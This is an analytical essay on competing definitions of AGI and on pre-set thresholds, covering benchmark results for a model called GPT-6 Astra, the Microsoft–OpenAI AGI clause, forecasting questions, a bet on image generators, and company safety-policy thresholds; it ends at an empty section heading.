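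Chollet and Bach can reach opposite verdicts on the same result, depending on when they start measuring learning. Suppose a person finishes an unfamiliar game in 100 moves and a model finishes it in 80. The model learned faster if we count from the first move, but far more slowly if we include everything each had experienced before the game, because the model has read more than a person could in thousands of lifetimes. Chollet's definition also counts prior knowledge and practice, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the moves in the game.

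### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

AGI Society collected results from many tests of Astra, most of them reported by OpenAI. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 41.4% on AutomationBench, and, with tools, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult questions from many academic fields). It also scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, presumably in the run with OpenAI's own memory features. The table compares these results with what each definition requires.

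| Criterion | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| General abilities, at no particular level (Agüera y Arcas) | It handles mathematics, computer use, programming and much else | Met, but earlier language models met it too |
| Almost anything that needs human intelligence, including physical work (Gubrud) | None of these scores involves physical work | Not measured |
| Highly autonomous, and better than people at most valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Scores on some computer tasks, but no comparison with workers across the economy | Not measured |
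| Median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks (Competent, in *Levels of AGI*) | High scores in some fields, but no percentiles across most tasks | At least Emerging; Competent not measured |
| A well-educated adult's ability in all ten domains (Hendrycks and co-authors) | Scores on mathematics and knowledge, but none on storing memories | Not measured |
| Learns new games as efficiently as people, counting only moves | Fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels | Met with OpenAI's memory features, but not on the Standard harness |
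| Learns as efficiently as people, counting all training (Bach) | No comparable measurement | Not measured; Bach thinks that current systems fail |

Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Astra clearly meets the loosest definition, and it meets one version of the learning criterion under favourable conditions. But even if everyone agreed to use one of the others, in most cases nobody would have the evidence to judge whether Astra meets it. Brockman might be right by the charter's standard, but these scores cannot show that he is.

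The lower scores are not good evidence against him either. Astra failed nearly six in ten tasks on AutomationBench, but we can't conclude that it is worse than people without knowing how people do on the same tasks. An accountant might fail most of a programming test and still be good at her job.

People can also easily credit Astra with other systems' achievements. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations for moving fluids. OpenAI credited the proof to a more capable internal model and used Astra to formalise and verify it. AGI Society points out that Astra can't necessarily do everything that several AI systems can do together. Mathematicians had not yet confirmed the proof when AGI Society published its comparison.

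AGI Society's own comparison is less strict about this. For Turing's imitation game, it relies on evidence labeled as coming from earlier GPT models. But GPT-4.5 did far worse on the test without its persona prompt, so a newer model might do worse than an older one if it is more knowledgeable or more reluctant to pretend to be a person.

Goertzel told Musser that he had used Astra and found that it did nothing he could not do himself, though it was faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Under a definition that requires only human-level ability, matching Goertzel would be a remarkable success. Speed matters under the charter, because a system that does the same work faster may well outperform a person economically. His complaint about creativity is more relevant, but it would need a test, and he would have to decide whether people without much creative spark count as generally intelligent,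 as they surely do.

### How much help a "highly autonomous" system can have

Of these definitions, only the one in OpenAI's charter requires autonomy, and it doesn't specify how much human help a "highly autonomous" system can receive. *Levels of AGI* grades autonomy separately from ability, since people may choose to supervise a system closely even if it could work alone. That makes sense for judging what a system can do, but estimating how many people an employer still needs requires considering both autonomy and ability.

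In a hypothetical test, a company gives an AI research agent 100 tasks that would each take a researcher eight hours. The agent completes 30 alone and another 50 after a person corrects it once, and it fails at the other 20. The company can truthfully report a success rate of either 30% or 80%, depending on whether it counts the tasks that needed a correction.

The agent may save a lot of work either way. Without it, the tasks would take researchers 800 hours. If checking each result takes half an hour, each correction takes an hour, and researchers do the 20 failed tasks themselves, they spend $50 + 50 + 160 = 260$ hours, about a third as much. An economist might consider this a huge change in the value of research labour, while a critic could reasonably object that an agent that needs correcting on half its tasks is not highly autonomous.

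As with remote assistance to robotaxis, an agent that notices when it is stuck and asks for help is more autonomous than one whose mistakes a person has to find. In the example, checking every result takes as long as making all the corrections. If the agent could reliably flag the 70 tasks it couldn't finish alone, nobody would have to check the other 30.

The kind of help people give also matters. Choosing a research question is a different contribution from fixing a line of code, even if each takes five minutes. A strict reading of "highly autonomous" might exclude a system that never chose its own questions, but it would also exclude many human researchers, whose employers choose their questions.

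### Grading the definitions themselves

Since the definitions give different verdicts, somebody has to choose between them. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones, a postdoctoral researcher at the Universidad Internacional de Investigación México, proposed a method for comparing them called DAF-AGI. It evaluates how well each definition would work as a public standard that independent judges could apply, rather than whether the definition is true.

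He sorted definitions into five families by what they count and graded an example of each as low, partial or high on five questions:

| What the definition counts | Could judges agree on a test? | Does it require breadth? | Is it clear about autonomy? | Is it clear about whom to compare with? | Does it stay stable over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
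| Valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of ability (DeepMind) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human cognitive domains (Hendrycks and co-authors) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency of learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

He did not add up the grades, because a total would hide where the definitions differ. He separately recorded who wrote each definition, who benefits from a particular verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can appeal, and who can change the rules. A company that profits from an announcement of AGI may still write a good definition, but the public has reason to want someone else to apply it.

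Aguilera Briones then tested the method on a claim he wrote to represent many real ones, that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim could hold only under the first family, and only if people accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. The result under the work-based definition was unclear because there was no evidence that AI had replaced workers broadly. The systems rated as Emerging under DeepMind's framework and did not qualify as AGI under the last two families. He also considered critics who would refuse to give a verdict because they reject any single definition.

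The phrase "a well-educated adult" can refer to two different standards, outperforming the adult on most kinds of task or matching the adult's full range of abilities. A system that beats such an adult in eight of Hendrycks's ten domains but cannot store new memories meets the first standard and fails the second. People who disagree about whether it has passed may therefore be comparing it with the same adult.

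A defender of the claim could reply that the demanding definitions require too much, because a system that does most of an educated adult's paid work shouldn't also need the same kind of memory. Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument about which definition to adopt, but wants people to make it openly. The choice of definition may also depend on its purpose. He notes that false alarms are tolerable in a definition meant to trigger early safety measures, but not in one that settles a legal right.

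The main limit of the method is that one person, Aguilera Briones, chose the definitions, sorted them, wrote the questions and assigned the grades. He checked whether his conclusion held under a different way of sorting the definitions, but he devised that one too. He acknowledges that independent people would have to apply the method before it could be considered validated.

At least one of his grades rests on a mistake that a second scorer would probably have noticed. He gave OpenAI's charter only a partial grade for clarity about autonomy because, he said, its position was implied but "unstated". But the charter's definition begins with the words "highly autonomous systems". A partial grade might still be fair, since "highly" is vague.

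Aguilera Briones based his verdict on learning efficiency on the low competition scores on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. Astra's results on the harder ARC-AGI-3 might now reverse that verdict, depending on which harness's results are accepted. His broader conclusion is more secure, because readers can confirm that the definitions measure different things without relying on any of his grades.

### The US government's "Super Intelligence"

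On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies don't have to change existing regulations, contracts or historical documents. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the order's text.

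The order's first section justifies the name on the grounds that today's leading systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes Trump's simpler reason: "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial. It's very powerful."

But the order's definition of "Super Intelligence" doesn't require any level of ability. Section 3 gives the term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. As Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains, that covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A program that recommends films would probably qualify. In ordinary usage, superintelligence means AI that surpasses people in every field, which is a much higher bar than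 AGI. The order gives the same systems a new name, which is not evidence that any of them has become more capable.

A bill in Congress uses nearly the same word for something very different. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the House five days before Trump signed the order. It would ban AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions that could destroy or disempower humanity. The bill defines its own term, because under the order's definition it would seem to ban film recommendations.

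The order's definition may be temporary. Section 3 also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition reflecting the capabilities described in the order's first section. The adviser had to assess whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order doesn't say whether the proposal will be public, and that only Congress can change the statute. By early December there was no sign that the White House had published the proposal, though Trump may have received it privately.

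A new statutory definition could have practical effects that the change of name does not have. If Congress replaced the current definition with one based on advanced capabilities, laws that now cover simple prediction software might stop covering it. Those laws would be unaffected if Congress kept the current term and added the new one alongside it.

Trump has also tried to spread the term "super intelligence" beyond the government. In late November he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates publicly traded companies, would soon make the term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). Neither the White House nor the commission immediately gave details. A binding rule would probably require formal rulemaking, and companies could challenge it in court as compelled speech.

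## Thresholds that were fixed in advance, and how they fared

People who agree to pay, stop work or admit defeat when a milestone is reached have to write down a threshold for it in advance. Later events then test how well they wrote it. Companies, forecasters and bettors have set several such thresholds for AI since 2019.

### The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 under a contract that gave it rights only to technology that fell short of AGI. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It defines AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board were to decide when a system met the definition.

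The clause left the decision to OpenAI's board but included no operational test for this hard-to-apply definition. The board also had a conflict of interest, because OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration. According to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Futurism, some Microsoft executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", but the company was so far behind in AI that it agreed anyway. The sources also said that OpenAI executives had discussed whether to declare AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is a small part of all valuable work, so such an agent would have been weak evidence of AGI under the contract's wording.

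A 2023 agreement reportedly added a profit threshold for AGI. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion, according to a report by The Information quoted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

Profit is a poor proxy for general intelligence, even though it looks more objective. A company could earn $10 billion a year for ten years by selling advertising next to a mediocre chatbot, and a system as capable as any person might earn very little if rivals sold equally good ones cheaply. Someone would also still have to judge whether the threshold had been met, because the systems only had to be *able* to generate the profits. According to The Decoder, OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, so anyone applying the measure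 before then would have been judging a business forecast.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early. The new agreement also made less depend on the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI. But its share of OpenAI's revenue would end once the panel verified AGI, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

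The announcement did not name the panel's members or the test it would apply. Siegler, who writes about technology companies, asked how a panel could define AGI when the companies themselves could not. A great deal of money would have depended on the panel's decision. If OpenAI owed Microsoft $5 billion a year (an invented figure), verification at the end of 2028 instead of 2030 would have saved OpenAI $10 billion. Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning* said the arrangement looked like "a recipe for a nasty lawsuit".

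In February 2026 a joint statement on Microsoft's blog confirmed that the definition and the process had not changed. Both were apparently dropped two months later, when OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison infers from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder also reported that it was gone.

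| Version | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A highly autonomous system, better than people at most valuable work | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's rights to anything that counted as AGI |
| 2023, as reported | Also the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI | The same rights |
| October 2025 | Not stated in the announcement | OpenAI, with a panel to verify | Revenue payments, access to research methods and some exclusive rights |
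| April 2026 | No mention of AGI | Nobody | Nothing that the companies have disclosed |

The clause lasted almost seven years, and OpenAI never declared AGI under it. The lack of an operational test caused trouble throughout, and changing who would judge whether AGI had been reached did not provide one. The companies eventually replaced the threshold with dates, which require no such judgment. When Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that he thought AGI was here, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft apparently no longer depended on whether he was right.

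### Four conditions for "weakly general" AI

Forecasters need a test that other people can apply. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus to predict when one system would meet four conditions. An earlier version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, used these conditions to define AGI itself. The title later changed to "weakly general AI", so passing the test now supports a weaker claim.

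| What the system must do, in the earlier version | Problem in applying the condition |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | The contest no longer exists |
| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | High scores turned out to be weak evidence of common sense |
| Score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Outsiders can rarely check the training data |
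| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play and explore all 24 rooms | Developers have little reason to run this particular test |

The system must also be "unified", able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question. This rule is meant to exclude a bundle of separate programs, but a company could satisfy it by training one language model specially for all four tasks, without making the model any better at other things.

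A saturated test makes a threshold easier to meet than its author intended, but the threshold is still simple to apply. Once systems easily score above 90% on Winograd schemas, for example, that condition stays satisfied and the other three decide the question. A defunct test leaves forecasters without an official result. The Loebner contest last ran in 2019 and never awarded its silver prize, so somebody has to decide which other test is similar enough.

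GPT-4.5's success in Jones and Bergen's experiment shows how difficult that decision is. Their interrogators had five minutes and mostly made small talk, whereas Loebner judges had asked contestants Winograd schema questions. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this condition is the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge who is trying to expose the machine can change tactics when a question fails, whereas exam questions are fixed. A model could therefore win most of its games in Jones and Bergen's experiment and still fall short of "reliably" passing a Loebner-type contest.

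A public demonstration can settle the question, and so can a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the conditions. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote. Brockman's remark about the AGI era would not be enough, because he did not claim that Astra had met these four conditions.

When the question resolves may depend on when someone tests a model, as well as on when a model can pass. If a model could meet all four conditions in January but nobody tried it on *Montezuma's Revenge* until December, the forecasters who predicted December would be right, unless the developers vouched for the model earlier. According to the Manifold prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus forecast once stood at 18 October 2025. One trader bet against the end-of-2025 deadline because of the Atari game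 and the requirement for a unified system. The October date passed without a system that resolved the Metaculus question.

### Three dates for general AI

Metaculus has a stricter question about the first "general" AI system. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* reproduces its conditions as of February 2026. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges ask difficult questions and both sides can send images and audio. It must control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must also average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions and do well at programming. These conditions only need to be possible for some people to meet, while the weaker question's conditions are supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person.

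Manifold's copy of the question resolves on whichever of these comes first: a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a vote by the author and two experts. This makes the question less likely to stay open because nobody has bought the model car, but it also lets developers settle a question about their own product with a credible statement.

Both forecasts are medians, so half of the predicted probability falls before the date and half after it.

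| Forecast made | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The more recent dates come from Metaculus' list of AI questions. The date for the weaker question barely changed over a good part of a year. The date for the stricter question became more than two and a half years earlier, and nearly all of that change came after February 2026, when the date was still April 2033. Forecasters may have become more optimistic about the robot or the long conversation, but we can't tell which from the medians.

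The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, got much later dates from its own panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. Its definition requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

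These dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most panellists will agree by then that AGI exists. A forecaster who gives that 80% chance and puts half of that probability before 2050 gives only a $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$ chance of AGI by 2050. Without the assumption, their median date is therefore later than 2050, more than twenty years after Metaculus's 2030.

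Two smaller comparisons suggest how much of the gap comes from the definitions and how much from the forecasters. On Metaculus, largely the same community gave dates about three years apart for the weaker and stricter questions. On the institute's panel, two kinds of forecaster differed by three years under the same definition. Neither difference is close to twenty years, but both could be much larger between Metaculus and the panel. A system could pass all of Metaculus's tests and still be worse than a good lawyer at running a case for two months, and the institute's definition also requires it to match good professionals in hundreds of other jobs. Metaculus users also choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon may be more interested in forecasting it.

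Asking both groups both questions would show how much of the gap comes from the definitions and how much from the choice of forecasters. Suppose Metaculus users gave 2035 for the institute's definition and the panel gave 2045 for Metaculus's. The definition would then account for about five years of the gap in each group, and the choice of forecasters for about fifteen. Without such a survey, the 2030 and 2050 dates are not enough to conclude that one group is simply more optimistic about AI.

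Some people already doubt that the stricter test is strict enough. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not feel comfortable calling the first system to pass the test "AGI". Only seven people had traded, so the number means little. But the market was created before any system had passed, so if the creator later refuses to call the first one AGI, he can fairly say that he raised the problem in advance.

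### A bet on image generators

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a commenter called Vitor $100 on how quickly image generators would improve. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw impressive pictures, but it often gave properties to the wrong objects or put things in the wrong place. Alexander thought larger models would soon fix this, while Vitor thought that truly solving it would require something close to full human intelligence.

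Alexander and his opponent agreed on five image prompts, including a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would get ten attempts at each. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one picture was right in every detail. Some models at the time would not draw people, so the pictures could show robots instead. If the two men disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

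In September 2022, after three months, Alexander announced that he had won with pictures from Google's Imagen. Many readers objected that some details were wrong. As he recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), the data company Surge AI had its professional labellers examine the pictures, and they agreed with the critics. He withdrew his claim and agreed to wait for the deadline. In 2025 Gwern judged that Alexander had won with pictures from ChatGPT.

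The problem in 2022 was with the judge. Even a standard as exact-sounding as "right in every detail" requires someone to decide whether a blurry object in a bird's beak is a key, and Alexander had an obvious interest in seeing one. Naming a judge in advance didn't prevent the early mistake, but it gave both sides someone to settle the dispute at the end.

The threshold was also lower than it might seem. If a model draws any one picture correctly 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

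$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89,$$

and the chance of succeeding on at least three of five such prompts is about 99%. A model that got four out of five pictures wrong would therefore almost certainly have won Alexander the bet. This doesn't make his victory unfair, since Vitor had accepted the terms. But the result is better evidence that such pictures had become possible than that image generators had become reliable at following instructions.

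The bet could not settle Vitor's broader claim that solving the problem would take something close to human intelligence. He could pay the $100 and still say that the models had learned composition without such intelligence, or that five prompts were too few to show that the problem was truly solved. As with the self-driving bets, the written terms settled only who won, and what the result showed about AI remained open to dispute.

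### Thresholds that trigger an action

AI companies also write thresholds into their safety policies. These differ from a label such as "AGI" because crossing one is supposed to change what the company does. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cyberattacks. In the April 2025 edition, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. A Critical model needs adequate safeguards even while OpenAI is developing it.

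On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach this level, according to Reuters, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it called Astra its first model at the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

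The pause in August shows how a company can use a threshold to decide when to act before anyone knows whether a model has crossed it. Suppose stronger controls cost $2 million and would prevent $100 million of damage if the model really is Critical. The controls are worth buying if the chance that the model is Critical is above 2%. At 10% the company should clearly act, even though calling the model Critical would be wrong nine times out of ten. The risk can therefore be high enough to justify the cost of a precaution even when the label is probably false.

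The wording of the Critical level still leaves a lot to judgement, such as how many systems are "many". OpenAI also decides for itself whether a model has reached that level, just as the first Microsoft contract let it decide whether it had reached AGI. But declaring AGI would have freed it from obligations, while declaring a model Critical adds some. A company might therefore be slow to admit that it has crossed a safety threshold, even if the admission also advertises how powerful its model is. OpenAI did declare Astra Critical. What followed would have surprised anyone who took "Critical" to mean "too dangerous to release", because the framework requires safeguards but does not forbid a release.

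Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Broadly, a model crosses it if it causes a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, so that two years' worth happens in one. The concept is clear, but measuring it requires knowing how fast progress would have been without the model. If a company's systems usually gain 15 points a year on some index and then gain 30 in one year, the pace has doubled. But if the company also tripled its computing budget that year, the model may account for only part of the speedup.

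The word "sustained" is also a problem, because if Anthropic waited for six months of evidence at double speed, it would make a year's worth of progress before declaring the threshold crossed. To act sooner, it would have to rely on forecasts or on signs such as how much research the model does by itself. This is a good reason to treat the threshold as crossed once that is likely, as OpenAI did in August with its stronger controls.

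### Anthropic changes its commitment

In its earlier policy, Anthropic had promised to pause if a model became dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards than the company had. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

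Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company might not make anyone safer. If it stopped while less careful rivals carried on, those rivals would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose influence and the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. That is a serious argument about what a company should do in a race. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, and a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close, because that is when a company has a lot to lose by pausing.

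Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, raised a different concern in Time magazine. He worried that without definite points at which development had to stop, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Anthropic's risk reports may well describe a gradual rise better than a single threshold could, but they don't commit the company to any particular response.

None of the five parts of a milestone covers this change. Even if Anthropic had kept every capability threshold, test and judge, the policy would have become weaker, because less would happen when a model crossed a threshold. Microsoft and OpenAI made a similar change in April 2026, when they stopped making payments depend on AGI. Thresholds that trigger an action therefore have a sixth part, the consequence, and critics who check only whether the definition has changed will miss a change in the consequence.

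The charge of moving the goalposts fits Anthropic better than it fits most of AI's sceptics. The company weakened its own commitment while its models were becoming more capable. In its favour, it made the change openly and gave reasons. The old promise was also less firm than it sounded, because the October 2024 policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a dangerous threshold without similar protection. Anthropic could change its policy alone, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI each needed the other's agreement to change their contract.

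## Whether a threshold for AGI can be fixed in advance

Microsoft and OpenAI abandoned their threshold for AGI. But in Scott Alexander's bet on image generators, the judge both sides had chosen could name a winner, so some written thresholds do work. Whether one could work for AGI depends partly on what people want to use the threshold for.

### The case for fixing one

Fixing a threshold in advance makes it harder for anyone to change the standard later. A sceptic who has named a pass mark can't dismiss a pass without admitting a change of mind, and a company can't announce AGI just because its newest model does something well. Companies have good reason to want to make that announcement. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that AI companies have loudly promised AGI within a few years, and that their valuations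 may partly rest on those promises.

It also makes forecasts checkable, as Rodney Brooks's three conditions did for his prediction about driverless Tesla taxis.

Finally, a threshold can determine when duties begin. A law can require an audit or start paying a benefit "when AI reaches AGI" only if officials can tell when that has happened. A threshold can offer all these advantages without capturing the true meaning of AGI, as long as it is clear and suits its purpose.

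### Cases that nobody foresaw

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most words for things in the world have *open texture*, which means that no definition settles every case that could arise. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes his example of a cat in the next room that someone can look at, stroke and hear purr. If it then grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, past use of the word "cat" would not determine whether it was an extraordinary cat or a new species.

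They also quote a real example, the word "mother". People could once assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Medical technology separated the two roles, and the old meaning of the word does not determine which woman is the "real" mother.

The argument against fixing a threshold for AGI in advance is that its writers can only plan for cases they imagine, and AI keeps producing others. Suppose a definition written in 2015 required a system to play chess at expert level. Language models were mediocre players at best in 2025, but as AI Snake Oil notes, a model with internet access can download a chess program and use it to play superbly. The definition's writers probably never considered whether this should count.

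The best reply is that a definition can settle most cases even if it leaves some open. Shapiro and Roberts explain that when an unexpected case comes up, people can decide it, let the word have two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Whoever sets a threshold for AGI can name somebody to make these decisions. That person would probably have many to make, since strange cases arise far more often with AI than with cats.

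Missing evidence can also be mistaken for open texture. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not distinguishing clearly enough between questions of meaning and questions of knowledge. For example, a large enough comparison of GPT-6 Astra with workers across the economy could mostly settle whether the model meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, without any change to that definition.

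Researchers might one day discover where general intelligence begins, if it has an underlying nature as gold does. Scientists once defined gold by the light it emits and now define it by its atomic number, but intuitively they have been talking about the same thing all along. No one has found such a nature for general intelligence, though, and Waismann himself listed intelligence among the concepts that elude definition. Lawmakers who need a threshold soon can't wait for researchers to find one.

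### People who value different things

People might disagree about AGI even if they could foresee every case. Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that people can dispute concepts such as art and democracy endlessly without being confused. He imagined a sport like skittles with no points system and no judges, in which the champions are whoever plays best. Some supporters care most about the speed of the bowling, and others about its direction, height or spin. Each group considers its own team the champions and has what Gallie calls "perfectly respectable arguments" for doing so. But no argument can end the dispute, because the groups disagree about what matters most in good bowling.

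On Gallie's account, a contested concept must credit somebody with a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts that people can rank differently, and it must be able to change unpredictably. People who use the concept must also recognise that others use it differently. AGI seems to meet these conditions. François Chollet cares most about efficient learning, OpenAI's charter emphasises valuable work, and each side knows about the other. If Gallie's account applies, further test results won't bring them to agree on a threshold.

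Gallie considered the objection that his teams might be playing different games. He replied that they are playing the same game if they all modelled their play on one admired team or tradition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* leaves open whether AGI has such a shared model. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but Ben Goertzel considers the human level an arbitrary point.

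One way to check is to have both sides argue without the word "AGI", with Chollet's supporters saying "efficient learner" and OpenAI's saying "general worker". If they then had nothing left to argue about, they had only been using one word for two things. If they still argued about which achievement matters more, Gallie's account would fit better.

People who disagree about values can still agree on a rule. Sports leagues have points systems for this reason. A football fan can accept that a rival team won the league and still insist that his own team played better football. Similarly, Chollet could accept that a system had crossed a stated threshold and still deny that it was truly intelligent. A threshold can therefore settle who has to pay or report, but it won't end the argument over what "AGI" means. Whoever chooses the rule also favours some people's values over others'.

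### A word that worked from a distance

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When each AI system could do only one thing, such as filtering spam, the differences between these ideas hardly mattered because every system was far from all of them. Now the best systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. She notes that serious people claimed AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was at least a decade away.

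The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared the situation to driving towards the Bay Area. For a driver in Nevada, "the Bay Area" is a good enough destination. Once she gets there, she has to know whether she wants San Francisco or San Jose, which are an hour apart.

This is a good argument against using "AGI" without an explanation, but not against thresholds in general. Toner herself recommends naming specific milestones, such as fully automated AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

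Vagueness is also easier to deal with than open texture, because people can see where the unclear cases are. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of agreeing to call a man "tall" if he is at least 1.835 metres. The line is arbitrary, since nobody would notice a difference of a millimetre, but it gives definite answers. Toner's milestones need similar agreed cutoffs. "Fully automated" research might mean that no person writes code, or that no person even chooses what to study, and AI could reach the two years apart.

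### When the test becomes a target

Precise thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If money or prestige depends on a test of AGI, companies will train their systems for it, and scores may rise much faster than the ability it is meant to measure. AI Snake Oil makes this objection to all definitions based on benchmarks, because they encourage developers to beat the benchmark without necessarily making anything useful.

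Suppose that to pass a test, a system must complete 90% of 1,000 published office tasks. At first it completes 70% of office tasks, whether or not they are on the published list. Its developer then trains it on the published tasks until it completes 95% of them, but its success rate on other office tasks rises only to 72%. The system now passes the test, although the general ability the test was meant to measure has barely improved.

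Testers can prevent this by collecting new tasks after the developer has handed over the finished system. On 400 new tasks, this system would score about 72%, give or take four or five points, and clearly fail. Developers could still train for the same kinds of task, but that matters less, because a system trained to be good at every kind of office work would have the ability the test is meant to detect.

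The remaining danger lies in whatever the testers don't check. If they read only finished reports, for instance, developers have an incentive to make the reports convincing, whether or not they are correct.

### Uneven abilities

Another objection is that AI systems are strong and weak in different places, so no single scale can be used to set a threshold. Suppose system A completes 95% of short technical tasks and 30% of month-long projects, while system B completes 60% of each. If both kinds of task count equally, A averages 62.5% and B averages 60%. If projects count double, A's average falls to about 52% and B's stays at 60%. Which system is closer to AGI depends on the weights, and nothing about the systems determines the right weights.

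People's abilities are uneven too. In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, the AI researcher Julian Togelius (2025) remarks that we are worse at some things than a raven, a cuttlefish or a 1980s home computer, the Commodore 64. We still license pilots and doctors, because an examiner can require a minimum score in each subject instead of ranking all candidates on one scale. For example, a minimum of 50% on both kinds of task would pass B and fail A without any need to weight the tasks.

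With separate minimums, a system cannot pass until its weakest ability does. AI could therefore transform programming years before it met a minimum for month-long projects. That delay may be acceptable in a licence, where a serious weakness could hurt somebody, but it would make the threshold a poor early warning.

### Whether crossing a threshold would change anything

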